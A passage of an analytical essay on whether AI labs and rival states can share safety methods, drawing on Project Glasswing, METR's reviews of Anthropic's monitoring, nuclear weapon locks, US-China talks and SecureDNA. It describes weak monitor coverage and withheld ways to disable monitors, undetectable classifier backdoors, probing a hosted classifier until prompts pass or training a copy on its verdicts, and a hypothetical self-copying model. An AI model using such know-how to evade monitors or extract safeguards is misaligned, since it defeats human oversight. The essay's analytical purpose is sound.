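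Open release can also work for some safeguards. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download. Users write their own rules, and the model applies them to each message. The rules are a little like Kerckhoffs's key, since a lab can keep them private and change them quickly. But an attacker can guess at the rules and practise against the same model, so a lab would be unwise to rely on the classifier alone to block weapons information.

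### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they can repair their own systems before attackers get similar models. Partners use the model over a network, through Anthropic or a cloud service such as Amazon's or Google's, so they don't need a copy of the weights.

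About 50 partners joined Project Glasswing at first, most of them organisations whose software the internet and other infrastructure depend on. In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. All the new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

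Choosing partners this way gives the model to the organisations whose repairs each protect the most people. It leaves out most small water companies and local governments, which Meserole considers especially exposed because their defences are weak. They might struggle to meet the security requirements anyway. Like the careless competitor, they need help because their security is weak, which also makes them risky to share with. They do still benefit when a partner fixes software they use.

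Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

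The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that the small number of patches was suspicious and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had already partly answered this. It said that many flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, that some patches had probably gone uncounted, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded, some of whom had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The 90 days ended in August for all the flaws it had reported by then, so Anthropic now has much less reason to withhold those details.

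The backlog is also a security problem. Anthropic had reported 455 flaws that had no known patch and confirmed another 827 that it hadn't yet reported, so it held a list of nearly 1,300 serious flaws in widely used software. Unlike a spy agency building a stockpile, it intended to report them all, but the list would be just as valuable to a thief. Reporting flaws more slowly helps the volunteers but keeps the list longer.

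Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, equally capable models, such as the Chinese GLM 5.3, were freely available by August. This is an untested opinion, but if it is right, the defenders' head start lasted only about four months.

### How outsiders reached Mythos

A small group on the chat service Discord got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's network location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks.

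Anthropic first said that it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report confirmed that in April a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

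These accounts probably describe the same incident, though The Next Web doesn't connect them. In both, the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, not a Glasswing partner. Anthropic could have had this breach even if it had vetted every partner perfectly or shared the model with nobody, as long as the contractors' systems could reach it.

The August report also revealed a larger failure on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons weren't running there. About 50,000 people, vetted only by outside companies, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody saw a warning.

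When Anthropic found the gap, it had another model search the old transcripts, and that model flagged 1,197 of them. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that didn't, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that finding the gap made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered, and it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

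Getting past the classifier required neither stealing its design nor finding a jailbreak. A competitor given the same classifier could make the same mistake, and a description of the mistake might help it more than a better classifier would. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The description is of little use to attackers because Anthropic has already closed the gap, but competitors and customers can use it against the company. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, possibly for that reason.

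### METR and the missing examples

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sees more of the labs' private material than almost any other outsider. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they monitored AI agents inside their companies. Competitors would be unlikely to give all this to one another. METR's role resembles that of the international bodies that Carnegie and Carson describe, which see secret evidence and publish conclusions.

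METR's conclusions have sometimes been critical of the companies. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but judged the published evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is the clearest test of what secrecy hides. The reviewers, working for METR, used the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards were good. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from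 the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic acknowledges in its public report that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but it gives the details only in the internal version. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a good reason, because the monitors watch Anthropic's own models. If the details leaked into training data, a model might learn how to disable its monitor and do so.

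The public report also included some embarrassing figures. One monitor checked only 0.2% of a large category of internal traffic, where all the recent hacking incidents had happened. If the monitor picks actions independently at that rate, it has only about an 18% chance of checking at least one of an agent's 100 harmful actions. A company trying to hide weak monitoring would probably have left out the 0.2% figure.

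The secrecy probably protected the method, but it also hid some of the method's weakness. Readers of the public version thought better of the monitoring than Jurkovic and colleagues did after reading the examples. In an April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it removes text that would increase the risk of misuse, but also text that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. An outsider who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which reason applied.

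Anthropic could often publish how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it. It asked Mythos 5 to review the draft of the August report, with access to internal documents. In its review, the model wrote that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and could have described it more abstractly instead. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out.

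Anthropic also has less reason to keep flaws secret once it has fixed them. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic could now describe the patched ones at little risk, much as software companies publish the details of a flaw after fixing it.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to METR's point about the missing examples. Seven weeks before the review appeared, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal use by agents, which may have fixed some of the weaknesses METR saw.

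In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls for more openness than better redactions would provide. Cotra argues that nobody has yet settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't develop one, and everybody has to rely on the auditor's judgement. This is a strong argument for publishing test results and incident histories, but a much weaker one for publishing instructions on disabling a monitor, which would add little to a measurement standard.

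METR's access has improved since it began work on the October review. Anthropic could veto publication of that review or remove any passage, though it did neither. According to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, with no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove private information from the review, but the terms let METR tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. An evaluator with the same right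 could warn the public that a monitor is weaker than it looks without revealing how to get past it.

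## Can rival states share safety technology?

If METR or a lab it inspects breaks their agreement, the other can go to court. Rival governments have no court to enforce their agreements, but the United States still told the Soviet Union how to put locks on its nuclear weapons during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Thirty years later, the United States refused to give China the same kind of help.

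### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Until someone enters the right code, the lock interrupts a circuit the weapon needs in order to arm, so a thief or a rogue officer can't set off a nuclear explosion. The lock doesn't protect against accidents such as a bomb burning in a plane crash, for which engineers use other devices.

In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases in Europe with members of Congress. At one base he found a single young American soldier with a rifle guarding German fighter-bombers that were loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were working on a coded switch, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO.

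Some early locks had four-digit codes. Someone trying one every ten seconds could get through all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. Later locks had longer codes and shut down after a few wrong guesses. With six digits and ten guesses, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of finding the code. A thief may try to wire around the lock instead, so the designers of later versions buried it inside the warhead, where nobody can reach it without wrecking the weapon.

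This made the locks much better, but also much harder to explain to a foreigner. Unlike a switch that needs a code, a lock that runs through the middle of a warhead can't be described without describing some of the warhead.

### What the United States shared, and with whom

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why the United States helped some rivals protect their nuclear weapons and refused to help others. He compares four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

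Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared the basic idea behind its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. It is unclear how much the sharing helped, since the Soviet state already kept its warheads under tight political control, at times in the hands of the KGB, and might have built similar locks anyway.

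In the 1990s China asked the United States for help with more advanced locks for its nuclear weapons. The United States refused because it feared that China would learn too much about American warheads from a proper explanation.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. The United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons. According to the *New York Times*, which revealed the programme in 2007, the money paid for things like helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. The United States again withheld advanced locks.

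Russia did get help with complex safety technology. Under an agreement signed in December 1994, American and Russian weapons scientists exchanged information on keeping warheads safe and secure. Ding's account covers these exchanges up to 2007.

### Why contact between engineers matters

Ding's explanation depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins showed how much this matters in *The TEA Set* (1974), a well-known study of scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was public, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from the published articles alone. Every successful team had been in touch with people who already had one running.

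Advising on a warhead is harder than advising on a laser, because neither side can show the other its workshop. The American engineer doesn't know how the foreign warhead is laid out and isn't allowed to ask, and the foreign engineer can't explain why a suggested design won't fit. They need many conversations to work out how to discuss the problem without discussing the weapon itself.

In Ding's account, complex devices pass between rivals only when the two sides' engineers already have a long history of contact. Engineers who have worked together know roughly what the other side understands and which subjects are off limits, and they have some idea of whom to believe. Sharing a simple device requires none of this, which is why McNaughton could share one in a speech.

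When the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to discuss warhead safety, some of their weapons engineers had known each other for six years. They had met during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The directors of the main weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that scientific exchange between China and the United States resumed after the political opening of the early 1970s, followed by cooperation on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. He remembers the Chinese as latecomers who were eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories began a formal exchange only in the mid-1990s. It collapsed a few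 years later, when a committee of the House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

### Kill switches and bolder deployments

The recipient of a lock has its own reasons to refuse it. Pakistani officials suspected that any American device in their warheads might contain a hidden "kill switch" that the United States could use to disable the weapons in a war. They had no good way to rule this out, because an engineer can test whether a lock opens with the right code but not whether it also responds to a signal that only the Americans know.

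A government can avoid this danger by taking only the idea and building its own lock. Pakistani officials have since said that their country developed its own coded locks. But if Ding is right about tacit knowledge, a recipient can't easily build a complex device from a description, and the alternative is a finished lock that it doesn't trust.

Whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it, a mathematical version of the kill switch, that users can't find by testing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The classifier behaves normally unless tiny changes to its input encode a valid digital signature. Whoever planted the backdoor holds the secret key and can make such an input at will. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, which current computers can't do if the signature scheme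 is sound.

That proof covers a recipient who can only query the classifier. A recipient with the file could look inside and might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and her colleagues also hid a backdoor from someone with the complete file and the training data, but only for certain simple types of model. A Chinese lab that received an American weapons classifier should still assume that it couldn't rule out backdoors by examining the classifier, as should an American lab offered a Chinese one.

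The sharer, by contrast, worries that a country with safer weapons may take more risks with them. Pakistan was thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles. With good locks, its generals might have felt able to keep assembled weapons near the Indian border, where a crisis could lead to their use within minutes.

The original locks on American nuclear weapons may have caused some risk compensation, where a safeguard leads people to accept more risk. The locks eased Congress's fears about bombs on allied aircraft, which made it easier to leave the bombs there. By the early 1970s the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody knows how many it would have withdrawn without the locks.

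Refusing to share American nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan didn't prevent the feared result. In 2011 Pakistan tested Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile for battlefield use, without those locks. The refusal at best delayed this, and American help might have made Pakistan's weapons harder to misuse.

### Other explanations for the four decisions

| Case | Device | Earlier contact between weapons engineers | Relations with the United States | What the United States did |
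|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Very little | Hostile | Shared the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Little, and late | Cool, with several crises | Withheld it |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Sanctions, then partnership after 2001 | Withheld it, but gave basic help |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | A lot | Mostly friendly at first, worse later | Shared it |

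Ding's argument fits all four rows, but some of the alternatives do quite well too.

Law explains only the Pakistan row of the table. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping anyone else make nuclear weapons, and it recognises only countries that tested one before 1967. Pakistan isn't among them, so officials could argue that improving its warheads would break the treaty. The treaty can't explain the other rows, because China is a recognised power and the treaty didn't exist in 1962. American secrecy law applied to every country, yet the government still found a way to talk to Russia. Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told the *New York Times* that the legal objection was nonsense and that any country that got nuclear weapons should get the locks.

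Political relations explain the difference between Russia and China rather well. In the early 1990s Russia was poor, fairly friendly to the United States and visibly struggling to look after its weapons. The United States had imposed sanctions on China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and in 1996 it sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during a crisis there. Political relations don't explain the Soviet case at all, since the United States and the Soviet Union had just come close to nuclear war.

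Governments also decide which scientists can meet. American scientists could visit a Soviet test site in 1988 because Reagan and Gorbachev allowed it. If good relations between governments produce both the friendships between engineers and the decision to share, the friendships may have mattered less than they seem to. Ding could answer that even a willing government can't transfer a complex device without people who can explain it. That seems right, but it only makes contact necessary for sharing, and an unwilling government can still refuse.

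Later events support this weaker version. At the end of 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia stopped most joint work on nuclear security, although the engineers had known each other for more than twenty years. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still meet at the centre, most recently in July 2026.

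Another possible explanation is posture, meaning how a country stores and deploys its weapons. China and Pakistan had small arsenals and kept warheads in storage, so locks would have removed less risk and might have encouraged both countries to put weapons on alert. Russia already had thousands of weapons spread over a vast territory, so American officials had much less reason to fear that locks would lead it to deploy them more boldly.

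The rule "share only with Moscow" is even simpler and also fits every row. Only Moscow had enough warheads to destroy the United States, so Americans had most reason to fear an accident or mutiny there. Under the decision rule given earlier, a very large H can justify sharing even with a bitter enemy.

Ding's four cases can't separate these explanations. The most informative case would involve a complex device, a hostile government and engineers who had known each other for years, and none of the four does. It is also hard to define "a lot of contact" without looking at whether sharing followed. The United States is the sharer in every case, and another country might have behaved quite differently.

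The archives and interviews help more than the comparison because they can show what officials worried about at the time. But people who spent years building relationships with Russian laboratories have a motive to believe those relationships mattered.

I would put most weight on the narrower half of the argument.

 

Enemies can share a simple safety idea without much trust, and the Soviet case is good evidence of this. In AI, for example, the advice not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning fits in one sentence, reveals no secret about anybody's model, and could spare a foreign lab the accident that Google had. A weapons classifier is more like the later locks. It took months of joint work by people with rare knowledge, and much of that work is hard to explain without revealing what the classifier detects.

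### Four kinds of AI safety work

Bucknall and colleagues take the question out of nuclear history and ask which parts of AI safety research rival states could safely do together. They look for four dangers:

- The work may advance what the best AI systems anywhere can do.
- It may help a rival to catch up.
- It may expose secrets, including ones that have nothing to do with AI.
- It may give somebody an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor.

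They apply these to four areas of research and judge verification and shared protocols to be easier than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verifier with access to the model and the dataset can confirm or refute the claim without learning much else. An investigator trying to discover what the model was trained on, however, might uncover something the developer wanted to hide. Likewise, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not reveal how to train a better model.

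The Open Skies Treaty worked similarly. Its members could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance roughly what the others could see.

Verification also carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see the site's physical security. Designing a tamper-proof meter for a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, which its maker won't want to give a rival. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden backdoors in the meter by developing such systems in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Park and Park's model supports this arrangement.

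Verification may look safe to share partly because so little of it exists yet. Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware verification as at an early stage, and they describe methods for mathematically proving that a model meets a specification as inadequate for language models. Rivals can study an unsolved problem together without either giving up an advantage, but they can't expect the work to protect anyone soon.

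Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, are low-risk to share because they mostly record what all the parties already know. The United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a lab should do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, without either learning a secret. Protocols are safer to share if they specify results and leave the methods to each side. For example, a requirement that no single person can copy a model's weights reveals less than a list of the measures that prevent it.

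Experts on each side learn very little from a protocol of this kind. It may still change what their labs do, since many accidents happen when people ignore well-known precautions. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write their own interests into international standards, which a country can then cite to keep out foreign products.

Infrastructure covers the computers and software that researchers use for safety work. Some of it is harmless, and Bucknall and colleagues single out general testing software such as the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which an international network of government institutes has used in joint tests. Sharing computing power is much riskier, because the same chips can run a safety experiment or train a weapon. But sharing a system also has an advantage, because each rival has a better chance of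 noticing if the other is using it to get ahead.

Evaluations test what a model can do, and the dangerous abilities are the ones most worth testing jointly. A tester can't judge a model's advice about a nerve agent without knowing the correct answer. Researchers may need to know where a country's power grid is weak to estimate how much damage a model could do to it. Britain and the United States have tested models together, but they already share most of their intelligence. A joint test with China would have to leave out these subjects or keep the sensitive details separate. Testing general honesty or obedience would raise fewer problems.

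Bucknall and colleagues say the harder areas may still be worth attempting. Their ranking leaves out the benefits of each area and covers only the risk side of the decision rule, so a project could pass all four of their checks because it achieves nothing.

### When safety work makes a model better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety technique that is also commercially useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). A competitor who learned the technique could offer a model that users liked better than one over a hundred times its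 size.

The model had become much better at doing what people asked, though it hadn't learned many new facts. That improvement is very valuable to companies, and to armies too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety work can make a system more suitable for deployment even if it doesn't make the system more capable. A general who won't use an AI system because it sometimes ignores orders may use one that reliably follows them.

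As a rough test, a method is safer to share if a lab that cared nothing about safety wouldn't want it. Such a lab would certainly want training on human feedback, but probably not a weapons classifier, which uses computing power and annoys customers. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, also pass this test. Many American officers disliked them because they added nothing to a weapon's power and might jam when needed.

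Some safety methods also make AI more capable. For example, a monitor that catches an AI agent cheating on its tasks makes the agent safer, but also helps its developer train a more productive one. Whether sharing such a monitor is worthwhile depends on how far behind the recipient is and whether it would soon find the method itself.

Rivals have also gained from each other in ordinary research. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998, and it helped to build the Chinese AI industry. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper models and which developers everywhere adopted. Since 2017 American researchers have written more AI safety papers with co-authors in China than with those in any other country, although they write most of their papers without foreign co-authors. A government that wanted to keep safety knowledge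 from China would have to start with the universities, and much of that knowledge has already reached China.

### The case for withholding technical help from China

A 1996 accident illustrates critics' fear that sharing safety advice with a rival will also improve its weapons. A Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed near a village just after launch. Insurers wanted outsiders to review China's investigation, and a committee led by a Loral executive sent its findings to the Chinese without an export licence. In 1999 a US House committee concluded that the advice had helped make Chinese rockets more reliable and could do the same for missiles. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. More reliable rockets would also make villagers near the launch site safer, but an explanation of why a rocket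 crashed is useful to anyone who builds missiles.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that the United States may again want to help a competitor improve safety in order to protect itself, as it did with permissive action links. But it warns that such help might also advance Chinese AI, and suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. RAND also thinks that experts from both countries should meet now, because later cooperation may depend on it.

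Others treat the American lead as a safety measure in itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lab with a rival a month or two behind can't risk stopping to fix a dangerous system, while a lab with a lead of a year or two can. By this reasoning, anything that helps China catch up makes the American labs less safe, even if it makes the Chinese ones safer. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was blunter in November 2026, calling the technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

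Critics also have more specific objections. Chinese companies must report software flaws to their government, so a private warning to a Chinese lab may not stay private. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a user who downloads a model can leave out the classifier that came with it. A tool that recognises dangerous requests can also be retrained to recognise political dissent.

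These objections are strong against sharing a classifier or a collection of attacks, but quite weak against sharing a general warning. The argument about preserving a lead depends on how the leader uses it. A two-year lead protects nobody if the leading labs use it to race one another, which there are several reasons to expect from models of technology races. Bessent's point about attacks can also support the opposite conclusion. If criminals are using Chinese models to break into American computers, Americans would benefit from better safeguards on those models. The safeguards wouldn't help against attackers working for the Chinese state, which could switch them off.

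### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to share technical knowledge to make this agreement.

Talks resumed under President Trump. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He thought China was interested because the United States was ahead. The two countries also agreed at the summit to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. But neither government's official summary mentioned their competition over technology, according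 to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Some former American officials wanted AI talks with China mainly for what the United States could learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that the talks offer valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn the same sort of thing about the United States.

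On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. Excluding them kept safety separate from the issue on which China most wanted concessions, but it also left the United States with less to offer.

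The leaders' summit in Washington later that week produced a limited agreement on AI. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two governments used almost identical wording, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called the Chinese statement light on details and reported no major breakthroughs.

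Treasury Secretary Bessent came closest to promising an exchange of methods on 10 November, when he said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These practices could range from a list of principles to a working test. A list of principles would fall under protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe, while a working test would fall under evaluations, which they consider hard.

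A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a useful alert could easily require the two countries to share technical information that they haven't agreed to share. Suppose an American lab discovers that one of its models has copied itself onto computers in both countries. If the lab reported only "a serious incident," the Chinese side could do almost nothing about it. To find the copies, Chinese engineers would need to know what traces the model leaves and perhaps how it got in, and that information would also reveal what the model can do and where the lab's security failed.

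Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only major operations. Neither version involves sharing technology. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips the same week.

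By 5 December neither government had reported that the promised exchange of testing practices had happened, and there was no public evidence that either had shared a technical safety method with the other. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Most of the contact that Ding considers necessary would have to be between engineers, which has a modest precedent. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how a Stanford centre worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on keeping nuclear and radioactive material away from terrorists. That collaboration drew on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists, and it began about fifteen years after the weapons laboratories had stopped their own exchange.

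## How can a partner use a method without receiving all of it?

American engineers would have had to explain advanced warhead locks to China in order to help with them. Software can let a partner use a method without seeing all of it. In February 2026, researchers from the United States, Europe, Israel and China described SecureDNA, a free system that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. DNA companies that use the system never see the list, and the people who run it can't read the companies' ordinary orders. The United States had put one of the Chinese organisations, BGI Research, on its Entity List in 2023.

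### Hosted services

A partner that uses a hosted classifier sends it a conversation and gets back a verdict, but never receives the classifier's file, training data or settings.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends that developers host AI tools that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A developer keeps control of a tool it hosts, so the framework would let it check users less strictly than it would for a download. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version of it over the internet, but only people with a non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. By the same reasoning, a lab could offer a hosted classifier to a competitor it wouldn't trust with the weights.

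A dishonest partner can still learn a lot from the answers. It can reword a forbidden request until the service lets it through, though the owner may notice this in the logs. It can also train its own classifier on the verdicts, which is much harder to spot. A competitor with a million conversations a day would collect a million labelled examples daily just by using the service as intended. The owner can slow both attacks by returning only "allow" or "block" instead of a score, because an attacker can use a score to tell whether each rewording is getting closer.

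Somebody also has to pay for the computers and staff that run the service. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello that hosting bills, legal fees and checking users were a burden, while American national laboratories expected to manage easily. A large AI lab is more like the national laboratories. The partner's difficulty is that its product now depends on someone else's service. If the service fails, the partner must either make customers wait or answer them without the check.

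### Lists of fingerprints

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in 2016 that they would share fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist images and videos. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. A platform checks the hash of each upload against the shared list, so it can block a video that another company identified first. The companies don't have to send one another the videos, and a list like this is cheap to run.

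An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms also use hashes that stay similar when someone crops or compresses a picture. These hashes keep enough information about the picture that in 2021 a researcher used them to reconstruct rough, thumbnail-sized images. A dishonest partner with the list and the hashing program can also test a file and alter it until it no longer matches, then post it.

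AI labs could share hashes of known jailbreaks in the same way. This would catch people who paste in a long prompt they found on a forum, but not people who reword it.

Hashes are also bad at hiding short items, because anyone can hash many guesses and see which ones match. That was a problem for SecureDNA, whose list consists of strings of 30 or 42 DNA letters and short pieces of protein. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a secret key that neither the DNA company nor the database holds. The company cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one with a random number. Separate computers called keyservers apply the key to the scrambled pieces, which they can't read. The company then removes its own scrambling and sends the resulting hashes to the database, which compares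 them with hashes of the dangerous pieces.

A dishonest company can't work out the list by guessing because the keyservers limit how many pieces it may submit. Even at the whole system's capacity of about 4 trillion DNA letters a year, trying all of the roughly billion billion possible 30-letter strings would take nearly 300,000 years, though a cheat would start with known viruses. Screening reveals each order's length, and any dangerous pieces it contains, to the database. Five keyservers hold shares of the key, and a thief would have to break into three of them before the shares next change, normally within a week or two.

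Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. It flagged 0.27% of the genes for refusal, and about one gene in 5,000 was a false alarm. The servers cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 a year. The software cannot stop a dishonest company from making a sequence that has been flagged.

A shared service can also detect patterns that no single user could. In an earlier test, 36 of 38 DNA companies shipped fragments that together could have produced the 1918 influenza virus, since none of them knew what the others were sending. SecureDNA can record which pieces of a dangerous sequence people have ordered anywhere, without recording the customers' names. People could similarly split a dangerous question between several labs' chatbots, so that each lab saw only a harmless part.

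But SecureDNA works by finding exact matches to a list, including variants that its builders predicted. A weapons classifier has to judge what a conversation means, and nobody can list every dangerous conversation. Cryptographers can run a model on text that stays encrypted, but this is far slower than running it normally. The limit on queries wouldn't work well here either, because a competitor needs a huge number of answers even for legitimate use.

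### How AI-designed proteins got past DNA screening

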